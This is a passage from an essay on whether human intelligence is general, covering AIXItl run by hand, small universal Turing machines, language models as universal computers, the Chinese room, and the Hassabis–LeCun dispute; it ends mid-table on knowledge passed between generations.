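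If l is smaller than the length of H, then H is not among AIXItl's candidates, and a person can be far better than all of them. AIXItl might still choose as well as the clerk would, for example because the task is easy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Even then, the guarantee is about claims, so H must also justify high claims when the clerk's choices are good. A program with both the clerk's judgement and the ability to justify it this way would presumably be longer than one with the judgement alone, and might not exist for the given t and l_P.

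Hutter writes, more optimistically, that if some program outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, within the same time apart from a very large constant factor. The same qualification about claims applies here. The result also assumes that l is large enough to include that program, so it is irrelevant to a clerk working with 20 bits.

One could try to get around the limit by choosing a different reference machine. On a machine where the program "1" means "ask the clerk what to do", one bit is enough to imitate the clerk perfectly. But then the clerk makes every decision and AIXItl adds nothing. It would also be impossible to prove much about the clerk's claims. The length of H is informative only if the reference machine doesn't already contain the person H is supposed to describe.

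### How long is a program for a person?

Nobody knows the length of H, but one can estimate it roughly from the information that goes into a brain or that a brain could store. Zheng and Meister calculate such figures for the genome, a lifetime of learning and the synapses (the connections between nerve cells). *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) cites Landauer's 1986 estimate of a slower rate of learning, about two bits a second.

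| Source of the estimate | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | 3 × 10^9 bases at 2 bits each | 6 × 10^9 |
| Learning, Landauer's rate | 2 bits a second for 100 years | 6 × 10^9 |
| Learning, Zheng and Meister's rate | 10 bits a second for 100 years | 3 × 10^10 |
| Synapses | 10^14 synapses at 5 bits each | 5 × 10^14 |

The two figures for learning assume the person never sleeps. Zheng and Meister call the genome figure a "vast overestimate" because it treats every base as a separate instruction for building the brain. Only a small fraction of the bases encode genes, and not all genes are active in the brain. Zheng and Meister also consider the synapse figure far too high because it assumes any combination of connections would produce a working brain.

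But the genome figure could also be too low. A genome produces a brain only with the help of a living cell, so a program would have to include the essential chemistry too. The laws of chemistry may take few bits to write down, but simulating an embryo's growth from them would be extremely slow. To stay within t steps per cycle, H might need a longer description of the finished brain.

The genome also doesn't include what a person has learned. Whether H has to include it depends on when the history starts. If the history starts on the day the clerk starts running AIXItl, H has to contain everything relevant the clerk has already learned. If it starts at the clerk's birth, H can receive the same experience as observations and can be shorter. Hutter similarly says that one can present knowledge to the agent in the first few cycles instead of building it in. But H would then need enough time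 to learn from it.

People might also learn a great deal unconsciously, in which case both figures for learning would be too low. Zheng and Meister respond with a well-known experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted to seeing lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the full 180, but learning this takes only log2(180/40), or about two bits. This is a good argument about one kind of visual learning, but it doesn't show that all unconscious learning is equally limited. Zheng and Meister accept that other routes for unconscious learning are conceivable, though they know of no convincing proposal.

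Hutter also raises the possibility that evolution, which has performed an enormous amount of computation, may have stored results in our genes that a short program couldn't reproduce in a reasonable time. In that case, H couldn't be compressed enough to be useful.

AIXItl would be impractical even if these estimates were far too high. Suppose H needs only 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, which is one six-millionth of the genome figure. With t = 1,000, one cycle would still take the clerk about 3 × 10^296 years. With the genome figure of 6 × 10^9 bits, the number of years has about 1.8 billion digits. A realistic t would make the cycle even longer. If H had to look at each of 10^14 synapses once per decision, the clerk would need about three million years per decision to run H alone.

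### AIXItl's choice or one's own

A person would probably do better by following their own judgement than by running AIXItl at any l they could manage. A clerk with a few hours per decision can use l = 4, and a clerk with a whole adult life can use l = 20. In Turing's code, the machine that prints alternating 0s and 1s is 141 bits long. A more compact code would shorten it, but 20 bits would still leave room for little more than fixed habits and very simple patterns. People use much more complicated policies when they learn a card game or get to know a new colleague.

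AIXItl could do better in some special cases. Suppose a 20-bit program generates a sequence of bits that looks random to people. A person would probably guess about half of the bits correctly, whereas a search through all 20-bit programs would find the rule. Then 33 years of calculation might be worthwhile if the sequence continued for long enough and AIXItl had candidates whose predictions could be justified.

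A person who relies on their own judgement can still use this method. If they suspect a simple hidden rule, they can test short programs on the sequence, without searching for proofs, and stop as soon as one works. But a clerk who has promised to follow AIXItl in everything can't overrule it when all million candidates are bad.

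## Would running AIXItl by hand make a person generally intelligent?

Nobody could finish a cycle of AIXItl with limits large enough to be interesting. But somebody who thinks that speed is a side issue can accept this and still argue that people are generally intelligent because of what they could run:

1. AIXItl is generally intelligent if its limits t, l and l_P are large enough.
2. A person with enough time and paper can run AIXItl with any limits.
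3. Anyone who can run a generally intelligent program is generally intelligent.
4. Therefore, a person with enough time and paper is generally intelligent.

The third premise is easy to leave out, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

One can doubt premise 1, because Hutter's theorem compares programs by what they can prove about themselves, and because AIXI itself can do badly with some choices of reference machine. But if AIXItl isn't generally intelligent, one can replace it in the argument with a program that is, such as a complete simulation of somebody's brain, if such a program is possible.

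Premise 2 is true in a strong sense. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) distinguishes between simulating another agent, which means getting the same results by any method, and emulating it, which means following the same procedure. Someone who multiplies 18 by 5 by halving 180 simulates someone who adds up five 18s, but doesn't emulate them. A universal machine emulates the program on its tape because it carries out that program's instructions. A clerk who follows AIXItl's instructions emulates AIXItl in the same way. In Rapaport's terms, simulation universality is therefore the ability to emulate any program.

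Neither of Rapaport's definitions mentions speed, and premise 2 is true only if "can" means "could, given unlimited time". A clerk could finish a cycle in a lifetime only if the candidate programs were too short to do much. So the argument depends on premise 3, and on whether being able to run a program *eventually* is enough for general intelligence.

### A universal machine with fifteen states

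Premise 3 applies to anything that follows rules reliably, including some very simple machines. In 1956 Shannon asked how small a universal machine can be, counting its states and symbols. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) surveys the answers. Marvin Minsky found a machine with 7 states and 4 symbols in 1962, and Neary and Woods found one with 15 states and 2 symbols. Nobody knows whether 15 is the minimum for two symbols, but three states are too few if the machine needs a rule for stopping.

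The fifteen-state machine has 30 combinations of state and symbol, so its rules fit on an index card. In state A, it leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right, entering state B if the symbol was 0 and staying in A if it was 1. In state B, it writes a 1 and moves right, entering state C if it read a 0 and returning to A if it read a 1. The other rules are similar, except that the machine stops if it reads a 1 in state J.

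With the right string on its tape, this machine can run AIXItl with any limits, so by premise 3 it is generally intelligent. A person can't run more programs than the machine, because both can run every program. If human thought is computable, the machine can run a program that makes all the decisions a person would make. Simulation universality therefore can't distinguish a person from a machine whose rules fit on an index card. One could call the machine generally intelligent, but then we would learn almost nothing about people by calling them generally intelligent.

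The machine is also slow, taking on the order of t^6 steps to simulate t steps of another Turing machine. Ignoring constant factors, simulating a thousand steps would take 10^18 steps, or about 30 billion years for a clerk who does one step a second.

Hans Kleine-Büning and Thomas Ottmann designed an even stranger machine, which has 2 states and 3 symbols and never writes anything. It moves around an infinite grid covered with a repeating pattern that contains the program. Its memory is its position on the grid, with the horizontal and vertical distances used as two counters. The machine is universal in a slightly weaker sense, since the pattern has to be there from the start. With known methods, its slowdown is doubly exponential, so simulating ten steps of an ordinary machine could take around 2^(2^10) steps, or about 10^308. If speed doesn't matter, premise 3 implies that this machine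 is generally intelligent too.

### Language models as universal machines

Computer scientists have proved similar results for language models. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B model to an external memory and used it to run the fifteen-state machine. Each prompt contained the rules for one state and the current symbol. A simple outside program stored the model's answer and fetched the next prompt. Only 29 prompts were possible, because one state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, and the model answered all 29 correctly. Schuurmans had set the model to always give the same answer to the same prompt, so it could keep running the machine for as long as the memory lasted. He also called the model's behaviour "brittle", and couldn't get it to handle "if-then-else" instructions reliably.

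The outside program did part of the computation in this experiment. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed it. In their setup, Gemini 1.5 Pro repeatedly reads two symbols near the start of a string, adds one or two symbols to the end, and moves forward by one symbol. It correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system that works this way.

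Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans showed in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) that even untrained networks with random weights can do this. They trained only a codebook, which translates the universal system's symbols into inputs for the network and the network's outputs back into symbols. The codebook handles one symbol at a time, so the network still has to apply the rules. An untrained network can't answer a simple question in English, so its universality isn't evidence of intelligence. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves "programmability", the ease of finding a prompt that produces the desired behaviour, but doesn't increase the range of possible computations.

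Their paper also contains a version of premise 3. If a computer can reason at all, they argue, then any universal machine can reason, so a language model's failures show only that nobody has found the right prompt. One could also say that a student who fails an exam only lacked the right instructions, though those instructions might have to contain most of the solution. Lewandowski and colleagues accept that a suitable prompt may be long and hard to find, and that limited computing time restricts what one can get from a model in practice.

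### The Chinese room

Even if running AIXItl by hand produces general intelligence, the clerk who runs it may not be the one who has it. The philosopher John Searle (1980) makes a similar point about understanding in *Minds, brains, and programs*. He imagines himself in a locked room with Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols by shape. People outside send in stories and questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he produces answers that nobody can distinguish from a native speaker's. But he knows no Chinese, so he doesn't know that one story is about a man who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

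In what Searle calls the *systems reply*, the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle finds it hard to believe that a person and some "bits of paper" could understand Chinese together if the person doesn't. He also suggests that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside the man, who still wouldn't understand Chinese.

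John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, thought this version supported the systems reply. In his draft *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1989), he points out that computers often run one program inside another. He calls the man's usual personality Man1 and the personality that results from following the rules Man2, and says that "Man2 knows Chinese and Man1 doesn't."

Searle and McCarthy disagree about whether anything in the room understands Chinese, but they agree that the man's ordinary self doesn't. This casts serious doubt on premise 3. If running a Chinese-speaking program doesn't make the man a Chinese speaker, it's hard to see why running a generally intelligent program would make the clerk generally intelligent. Searle assumes that the system's answers are perfect, so his argument doesn't show that the whole system lacks general intelligence, at least if general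 intelligence is a matter of what a system can do.

The clerk and AIXItl can have opposite goals. Suppose AIXItl is playing chess for a reward, and the clerk has bet on its opponent. A clerk who follows the instructions will still make AIXItl's moves and may lose the bet. If a different clerk does each step, guided by the kind of note Turing described, the moves will be the same, although no single clerk has run the program.

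Another objection is that the clerk's marks may not amount to AIXItl at all. Searle later argued that the symbols in the room could just as well stand for chess moves or stock-market predictions. McCarthy replies that this is very unlikely for a long text, because every new sentence restricts what the earlier symbols can mean. For the same reason, a simple substitution cipher in English usually has only one solution once the message is longer than about 20 letters. A long run of AIXItl should be similarly hard to interpret as something else.

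### What counts as part of the system

A more ambitious defence of premise 3 is that the paper and instructions become part of the clerk's mind. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that objects outside the body can be part of thinking. By its *parity principle*, something in the world is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking inside the head. For example, a player of the video game Tetris can rotate a falling shape mentally or press a button to rotate it on the screen. If a brain implant did the same rotation as the computer, we might well count it as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that the rotation on the screen should then count too.

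Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a tool can affect somebody's thinking without being part of it. But even if Clark and Chalmers are right, their principle doesn't support premise 3. To apply it, we have to ask whether AIXItl's calculations would be the clerk's own thinking if the clerk did them mentally. The man who memorizes the rules does just that, and he still doesn't know Chinese. Also, the Tetris player uses the rotated shape to decide where to put the piece, whereas the clerk doesn't need to know what any of the symbols are for.

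In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Peter Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, requires every comparison of abilities to fix a *system boundary*, which specifies what is part of the system. He doesn't try to find the true edge of the mind. His example is a language model that works with a controller, a program that writes prompts, checks the answers and decides whether to try again. If the boundary includes the controller, its work counts toward the computation used to get an answer, but if the boundary includes only the model, the controller's prompts are outside help.

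There are several places to draw the boundary around a clerk:

| Inside the system | Outside help | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk only | Instructions and notes on paper | Follow one written rule at a time |
| Clerk, AIXItl's instructions and paper | None | Make AIXItl's choices, at the cost of doing every step |
| Clerk and blank paper | None | Whatever the clerk can work out |

The argument starts with a clerk who has AIXItl's instructions, but its conclusion is about a person who has only paper. It seems convincing partly because this change is easy to miss.

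Sunehag also measures a component's contribution by changing only that component, for instance by removing a chess engine's book of opening moves. If we replace the clerk with another careful clerk or a computer, AIXItl makes the same choices. If we keep the clerk but replace the instructions with those for noughts and crosses, the clerk plays noughts and crosses. The choices therefore come from the instructions, and the clerk affects only the speed and the number of mistakes.

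### Inventing and improving programs

The best reply is that people do more than follow instructions. They also notice that a problem needs a method, invent or choose one, and change it when it works badly. Hutter, for example, devised AIXItl himself. A baker who keeps throwing away bread might start writing down each day's sales, notice that they fall when it rains, and bake less when the forecast is bad. The fifteen-state machine does nothing like this until somebody gives it a program that does.

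This is a good reason to call people generally intelligent, but it replaces the original argument. The baker doesn't need to be able to run AIXItl, and the fifteen-state machine could also invent methods if it had the right program on its tape. The two differ in what they can already do, not in what they could do with the right instructions.

It also raises the question of how far people can improve their own methods. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether learning has a kind of universality, a level of ability at which a system can keep improving itself without limit. Human-level intelligence might fall short of that level. People might build an AI as capable as themselves, which might build another just as capable, without any of them ever making a better one.

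Hall first considers the evidence against such a level. Chimpanzees learn, but they "will never create even a chimp-level AI". Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, early programs designed to make their own discoveries, worked well at first but then stopped making progress. A more general reason for doubt is that a system needs strong built-in assumptions to learn quickly, and these restrict what it can learn.

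On the other side, Hall points out that people can learn to work with four-dimensional objects although they can't picture them. He also thinks the enormous difference between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved needs a qualitative explanation. But he finds science the most convincing example. An individual has limited memory, eventually dies, and may get stuck on a wrong assumption. The scientific community can replace its members and try many assumptions at once, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn.

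He concludes that the scientific community is universal and that the average individual may be "just below" that level. He estimates that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, which he says agrees with the roughly 1% of people who become scientists or engineers. This is weak evidence, because only about 0.4% of people score 140 or more on the usual scale, and the number of people who do a job is a poor guide to how many could do it. The community is also a different system from any of its members, so its success doesn't show that an individual could keep improving without limit, even with unlimited time.

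### Evidence for unlimited improvement

No finite record can prove that a system will keep improving forever. AM, for example, seemed to be doing well before it stopped. A long series of improvements would make the claim more plausible, as long as the system boundary stayed the same. A researcher who gets better results after moving to a university with a better library hasn't necessarily become better at improving.

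Sunehag proposes a criterion for self-improving AI that could serve as a stricter test. Each system must help build the next one, which must need less work to achieve a similar improvement, or achieve a bigger improvement with the same resources. This must continue through the whole series. For example, if a system needs 100 days of work to make its successor 10% better at some set of tasks, the successor should need fewer than 100 for the next 10%. Sunehag counts work because having more researchers or computers working in parallel can be enough to speed up progress.

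Science may not pass this test. Sunehag cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort was rising while research productivity was falling across a range of industries, products and firms. The exponential progress that Hall sees in science and technology could therefore come partly from more people doing research.

This doesn't refute Hall, because his definition doesn't require improvement to get easier. A system could improve forever even if every improvement took twice as much work as the last. If it always worked at the same speed and the first improvement took a year, the tenth would take 512 years and the thirty-first about a billion.

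Hall tries to separate the limits of learning from speed, so his universality has the same weakness as simulation universality. A short program could run AIXItl with larger and larger limits, and Hutter expects this to bring its behaviour closer to AIXI's. If this counts as unlimited improvement, the fifteen-state machine can also improve without limit, given the right tape. To distinguish people from that machine, we have to ask how much they can improve in a limited time.

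## Is human generality a threshold or a matter of degree?

People lived by hunting and gathering for most of our species' history, and people with much the same brains later developed calculus, jet engines and tax systems. Chimpanzees have done nothing similar. One explanation is that our ancestors crossed a threshold, and that any mind above it can in principle understand anything. People would then differ from each other and from superintelligent machines only in speed and memory. The other explanation is that generality comes in degrees, and that people have more of it than chimpanzees but even the cleverest people can understand only a small part of what there is to understand.

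A threshold would support the idea that speed is secondary. If generality comes in degrees, it's harder to see why a clerk who needs a billion years should count as fully general.

### The case for a threshold

In the 2023 post *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis argues that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't. Ruthenis fears that AI safety methods developed on systems below this threshold will stop working on systems above it.

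Two analogies make the idea less strange. The first is Turing-completeness. A set of rules that falls just short of it can't run some programs at all. The second is probability theory, where a few reasonable requirements leave only one correct way to handle uncertainty. Somebody who violates these requirements by giving both rain and no rain a 60% chance would be willing to pay £1.20 for two bets that together pay out £1.

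Ruthenis thinks human thought has the same kind of universality, because we can imagine any mathematical object and can treat a complicated system as a single unit, as when we think of a mass of traders as a market or a series of chess moves as a strategy. If everything in the universe has a mathematical description, we can in principle understand all of it. Some systems may be too big to hold in our heads, but writing things down helps, and Ruthenis calls what remains "a quantitative limitation".

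Ruthenis also argues that any agent in the real world needs this ability. The world is bigger than the agent's mind, so the agent has to summarise it, and each level of summary has its own rules. For example, a ball doesn't behave like the particles it consists of. Since the agent can't know which kind of summary it will need next, it must be able to model anything. This seems too strong, because a crow's mind is also smaller than the world, and crows survive without being able to model particle physics.

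The physicist David Deutsch goes further in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that we can understand any explanation that anyone could. He argues roughly that brains are capable of universal computation, so if another being understood something we didn't, we could only be lacking speed or memory, and we can add both with computers. Deutsch thinks that insisting the thing would still be beyond us is no better than appealing to the supernatural. He also points out that universality often arrives suddenly. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, but ten digits whose value depends on their position can represent a number of any size.

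The argument is weakest where it moves from computing to understanding. Somebody who simulated the other being's brain on paper might understand its thoughts no better than the man in Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese. Speed and memory may also be part of understanding. If the shortest proof of some theorem had a billion steps and no helpful structure, a person could check every line and still never see why the theorem was true.

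One can also argue for a threshold by comparing humans with chimpanzees and with a superintelligence. Human civilisation has done many useful things that chimpanzees would never do, however long they had. It is hard to name a useful thing that a superintelligence could do and human civilisation never could, even if the superintelligence might finish in an afternoon what would take us centuries.

The argument depends on the word "never". Suppose a machine works a billion times as fast as all human researchers together and spends 20 years on a problem. We would need 20 billion years to do the same work, which is longer than the universe has existed. Even giving civilisation until the end of the universe sets a time limit. Within any time limit, a large enough difference in speed means that the faster machine can finish work that we can't.

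Turing-completeness is a sharp threshold only if memory is unlimited. A machine without a tape can do more as it gains states but never becomes universal, and brains without paper presumably also differ by degree. With unlimited paper, the fifteen-state machine is already above the threshold.

### How low is the threshold?

This is the main objection of a commenter on the post called cfoster0, who thinks that if there is a threshold, many animals and machines crossed it long ago. Turing-completeness is a very low bar, and it is also the last one, since no further kind of computation lies beyond it. So what exactly is supposed to have jumped when humans appeared? The commenter considers three candidates:

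- **Architecture**, the basic layout of the system. There is a real threshold here, because a controller with a memory that it can read and write can run programs that a controller alone can't. But many animals seem to have both parts, and so does every ordinary computer.
- **Algorithm**, the general method of learning and planning. AIXI's method is one example. No known method is efficient at everything, and cfoster0 sees no reason to think that people have a secret one that other animals lack.
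- **Content**, everything the system has learned. People are far ahead here, because language lets each generation start from what the last one knew. But content builds up gradually.

A thought experiment supports the point about architecture. Suppose a trainer taught a chimpanzee the fifteen-state machine's rules, using coloured tokens. With unlimited tokens and patience, the chimpanzee would have simulation universality, but nobody would expect it to design jet engines.

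Ruthenis agrees that Turing-completeness isn't enough, and thinks a general mind also needs a planning method that can use any new concept as soon as the mind has formed it. Suppose you forgot how to play noughts and crosses, then learned the rules again an hour before playing against a machine that moves at random. You would probably win most games. You might practise in your head, but first you would look at the rules and notice, say, that the centre square lies on four lines and a corner on only three. By contrast, Ruthenis thinks an animal learns what a thing is and what to do with it in a single step, as when it tries a new fruit and finds that it tastes good.

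The commenter replies that AIXI already plans with every concept a computer can express. It meets Ruthenis's two conditions perfectly, but nobody can run it, and the runnable versions are weak. If a universal planner is useless without efficiency and good content, then we may need to explain those instead. The noughts and crosses example also requires somebody to explain the rules. Animals can't take that test because they have no language, so it can't show whether they also lack a planning method. But language may itself have required the planning method Ruthenis has in mind, in which case the two explanations would be very hard to tell apart.

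Ruthenis's qualifications make the threshold even harder to observe. The general part of a mind may have little computing power, or instinct may override it most of the time. Ruthenis says that people are not generally intelligent when they aren't concentrating. A system just above the threshold would therefore behave almost exactly like one just below it, and Ruthenis accepts that they would be very difficult to tell apart from outside. So the threshold view is mainly a claim about how minds work inside, and even if it is true, most of what we can observe about a mind's abilities comes in degrees.

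### Looking for something people can't understand

cfoster0 asked Ruthenis what the world would look like if there were no threshold. Ruthenis's answer was that we would keep meeting things we couldn't make sense of. An octopus might carry out a long series of actions that always ended well for it, and we would have no idea why. In fact we can usually work out what an animal is doing, even when it does it better than we could.

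The commenter is not persuaded, because the behaviour of animals and of the universe did start out as a mystery to us. Reaching our current understanding took a very long time, a great deal of shared work and steadily better instruments. A gradual process explains that history at least as well as a threshold does.

We might not recognise something incomprehensible if we saw it. A short program can generate bits that look random to people, and if something in nature worked that way, we would probably call it noise. Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth author (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people feel general only because they can't see their own blind spots. They are right that the feeling proves nothing, but a perfectly general mind wouldn't see any blind spots either, so the feeling can't show whether people have them. Making progress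 requires a task with a known answer that people can't find.

### Predicting random Turing machines

Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, suggests such a task: predicting what a complicated Turing machine, picked at random, will do. Armstrong thinks we would be "pretty hopeless" at this. We learn well when a problem comes in a form that suits us, but we would score very low on the sort of scale that puts AIXI at the top.

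Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, replied to Armstrong that nothing with limited computing power could predict random Turing machines. If every possible mind fails the test, failing it isn't evidence of a limit particular to people.

Both of them have a point, as two small machines illustrate. Among the five-state, two-symbol machines that start on a blank tape and eventually stop, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. A clerk working at one step a second would need about a year and a half without sleep to follow it to the end, while a laptop needs less than a second. With a one-day limit, only the laptop would finish. But no physical computer could follow a certain six-state machine to the end, because it stops only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on). Mathematicians know that it stops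 because its behaviour is regular enough for a proof to skip ahead, but there may be no such shortcut for a typical complicated machine.

Wei Dai's reply therefore defeats Armstrong's test as it stands, but a small change fixes it. The test could measure how many random machines people predict in a day, rather than whether they can predict them, and compare that number with a computer's. People would do very badly at following the machines step by step. They might do better at finding shortcuts, although the people who do this for small Turing machines also rely heavily on computers.

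Wei Dai also asks how Armstrong would explain the range of things people can learn. Humans have specialised in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, before evolution could produce a species adapted to any of them. This would be surprising if having a general mind were a bad way to become good at a particular task. Armstrong answers that people are poor general intelligences by any objective measure, but that a little understanding and planning can achieve a lot, especially in a society that can build on its past.

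Wei Dai thinks that as evolution slowly makes a species cleverer, its technology might take off at some point even though its members are still not very general on an absolute scale. This is also a threshold, but it differs from Ruthenis's because the jump is in what the species achieves, and the minds of its members may have changed only slightly.

### Hassabis and LeCun

Two of the best-known people in AI had the same disagreement in December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, his main example was chess, which people are bad at because they can't explore the tree of possible moves fast enough or remember enough of it.

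Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. But he argued that a general system can, "in the Turing Machine sense", learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he described brains as approximate Turing machines.

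"Learn" is a much stronger word than "carry out", because a learner has to find the program. By the diagonal argument, every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, however much time it has. So if Hassabis means that one fixed learner could pick up every computable pattern just by observing it, the claim is false even with unlimited resources. The claim is true if the data can include instructions, because a person could be told the rule and follow it. But that is only simulation universality, since whoever wrote the instructions had already found the program.

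LeCun answered that a trained human brain with an infinite supply of pens and paper is clearly Turing-complete, but horribly inefficient for the vast majority of computational problems. He compared it to a two-layer neural network, which in theory can approximate any function as closely as one likes, but would have to be impossibly large for most interesting functions. He also called the disagreement largely one of vocabulary, and he seems to be right. Neither man denies that people have simulation universality, and neither thinks they can use it to play chess at a computer's level. They disagree about whether "general" should describe what people can compute in principle or what they can compute efficiently.

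Chess is an odd test of generality because it measures how good people are at one thing rather than how many things they can do. Somebody who is mediocre at a thousand unrelated jobs is still general.

Hassabis preferred to stress how amazing it is that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. These inventions are better evidence of range, but they were the work of a great many people. Players gave the queen its modern move only in the late fifteenth century, after some nine hundred years of chess. What people did together doesn't prove that a lone hunter-gatherer with unlimited time could have invented the game, although that may be true.

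### LeCun's counting argument

LeCun also made a counting argument. Suppose an eye sends the brain a picture made of black and white dots, and the brain has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the picture contains a face. With two dots there are four possible pictures. A rule for answering assigns yes or no to each picture, so there are 2^4, or 16, possible rules. With three dots there are eight pictures and 256 rules. With n dots there are 2^n pictures and 2^(2^n) rules.

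The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are about 10^301,030 possible pictures and 2^(10^301,030) possible yes-or-no rules for classifying them. LeCun supposes that the brain has 10^14 connections and that 32 bits are enough to describe each one. Describing a whole brain then takes at most 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains, which can follow at most that many rules. This is a tiny fraction of the possible rules. LeCun concludes that people are "ridiculously" specialised, and Goldfeder and colleagues repeat the argument without the figures.

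The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to any system with finite memory, not just to people. A system that can hold B bits can follow at most 2^B different rules. To be able to follow any yes-or-no rule about pictures of n black or white dots, it needs 2^n bits. The table shows the largest n that various systems could handle, assuming 32 bits per connection for all the brains.

| System | Bits | Largest picture for which every rule could fit |
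|---|---|---|
| Honeybee brain with 10^9 connections | 3.2 × 10^10 | 34 dots |
| Laptop with one terabyte | 8 × 10^12 | 42 dots |
| Chimpanzee brain, if it has a third as many connections as ours | 1.1 × 10^15 | 49 dots |
| Human brain | 3.2 × 10^15 | 51 dots |
| One bit on every atom in the observable universe | 10^80 | 265 dots |

A computer made from the entire observable universe would not have room for every rule about pictures of 17 by 17 dots. If people are ridiculously specialised by this standard, so is everything else that could exist. By the same standard, people are only two dots ahead of chimpanzees, so it can't explain the difference that leads anyone to call people general.

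Counting rules treats them all as equally important, but almost all of them are long lists of unrelated answers. Someone who knew such a rule's answer for every picture except one would still have to guess the last. A mind can store a rule like this but can't learn it from examples, so failing to learn it doesn't show that the mind is specialised. The Legg–Hutter measure gives these rules almost no weight because each needs a very long program.

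LeCun would have a better case if he counted only rules that a short program can apply quickly, such as saying yes if the number of black dots is odd. A laptop can apply this rule to a million dots in a few milliseconds. A person can't do this by looking at the picture, and counting one dot a second would take more than eleven days, with a good chance of losing count. This is a real human limitation, but it is one of speed and accuracy. It therefore supports LeCun's complaint about inefficiency, and his figures about the optic nerve don't strengthen that complaint.

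### Does breadth have to cost strength?

Goldfeder and colleagues say that people who call humans general are arguing in a circle, because they take the range of human abilities as the standard of generality and then find that humans meet it. In their view, the fact that people can become plumbers, surgeons or mathematicians doesn't show that humans are general, because we adapt well only to tasks like those our ancestors faced. Even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had likewise argued in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) that "human-level" and "general" are different things because humans aren't general intelligences.

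The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who defines generality as whatever people can do, but not against someone who compares people with other systems using a standard that doesn't refer to people, such as the Legg–Hutter measure. Mathematics and surgery also seem far from anything our ancestors had to do. One can always describe them as combinations of older skills, such as counting and using tools, but then it is hard to say what task would fall outside the human range.

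Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that generality is impossible with limited resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, they reason, each task gets practically nothing, and a specialist will do better. But a system doesn't have to divide its effort this way when tasks have something in common. A child who learns to add on paper can add any two numbers without dividing effort among the infinitely many possible sums. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, and that it hurts when they compete.

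How often tasks compete is an empirical question, and Armstrong offers a toy model of what could follow from the answer. In the model, each mind has a score from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific ability, and its power is the three scores multiplied together. A balanced mind with scores of 10, 10 and 10 has a power of 1,000. A mind with 20, 20 and 5 has 2,000, and a social specialist with 100, 5 and 5 has 2,500. If all three are equally hard to make, the specialist gives the most power for the effort, even though multiplying the scores rewards balance. Armstrong also supposes that combining a social specialist and a spatial specialist in one brain might give only 21, 21 and 5, for a power of 2,205, which is less than either had alone. He made these numbers up to show that breadth could come with a large loss of ability. With different numbers, the loss could just as well be small.

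Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace the goal of general intelligence with that of building systems that can quickly learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They call people "specialized creatures" but also say that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". Most people who use the phrase "general intelligence" mean little more than that. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* quotes LeCun as saying that real intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without prior training. Ruthenis makes almost the same point with the example of noughts and crosses, but thinks people are fully general, while LeCun thinks they aren't general at all.

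### People and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's position falls between the two. He accepts that no mind is perfectly general, since every mind learns some things more easily than others. But he thinks there is a real gap in generality between humans and chimpanzees. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, while people build both, along with many things our ancestors never had to build. Evolution selected our ancestors for tasks like chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting abilities were good enough to build Moon rockets.

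cfoster0 suggests that people have better content, and this is part of the explanation. Ruthenis points out that our species had brains of the modern size for thousands of years while it still lived by hunting and gathering, long before it built rockets, so the brain can't be the whole explanation. Content can't be either, because something about the chimpanzee's brain prevents it from taking in most of the content people offer it. In the 1960s the psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee called Washoe much like a human child and taught her sign language. She learned more than a hundred signs, but a human child in the same surroundings goes on to tell stories and ask how the fridge works.

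Whatever is missing may still be a matter of degree. Suppose every generation makes one unit of new discoveries and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If the share is one half, a generation knows its own unit, half of its parents' unit, a quarter of its grandparents' and so on, so its total never exceeds 2 units. The table gives the totals for other shares after 1,000 generations, or roughly 25,000 years.

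| Share passed on | Knowledge after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 units |
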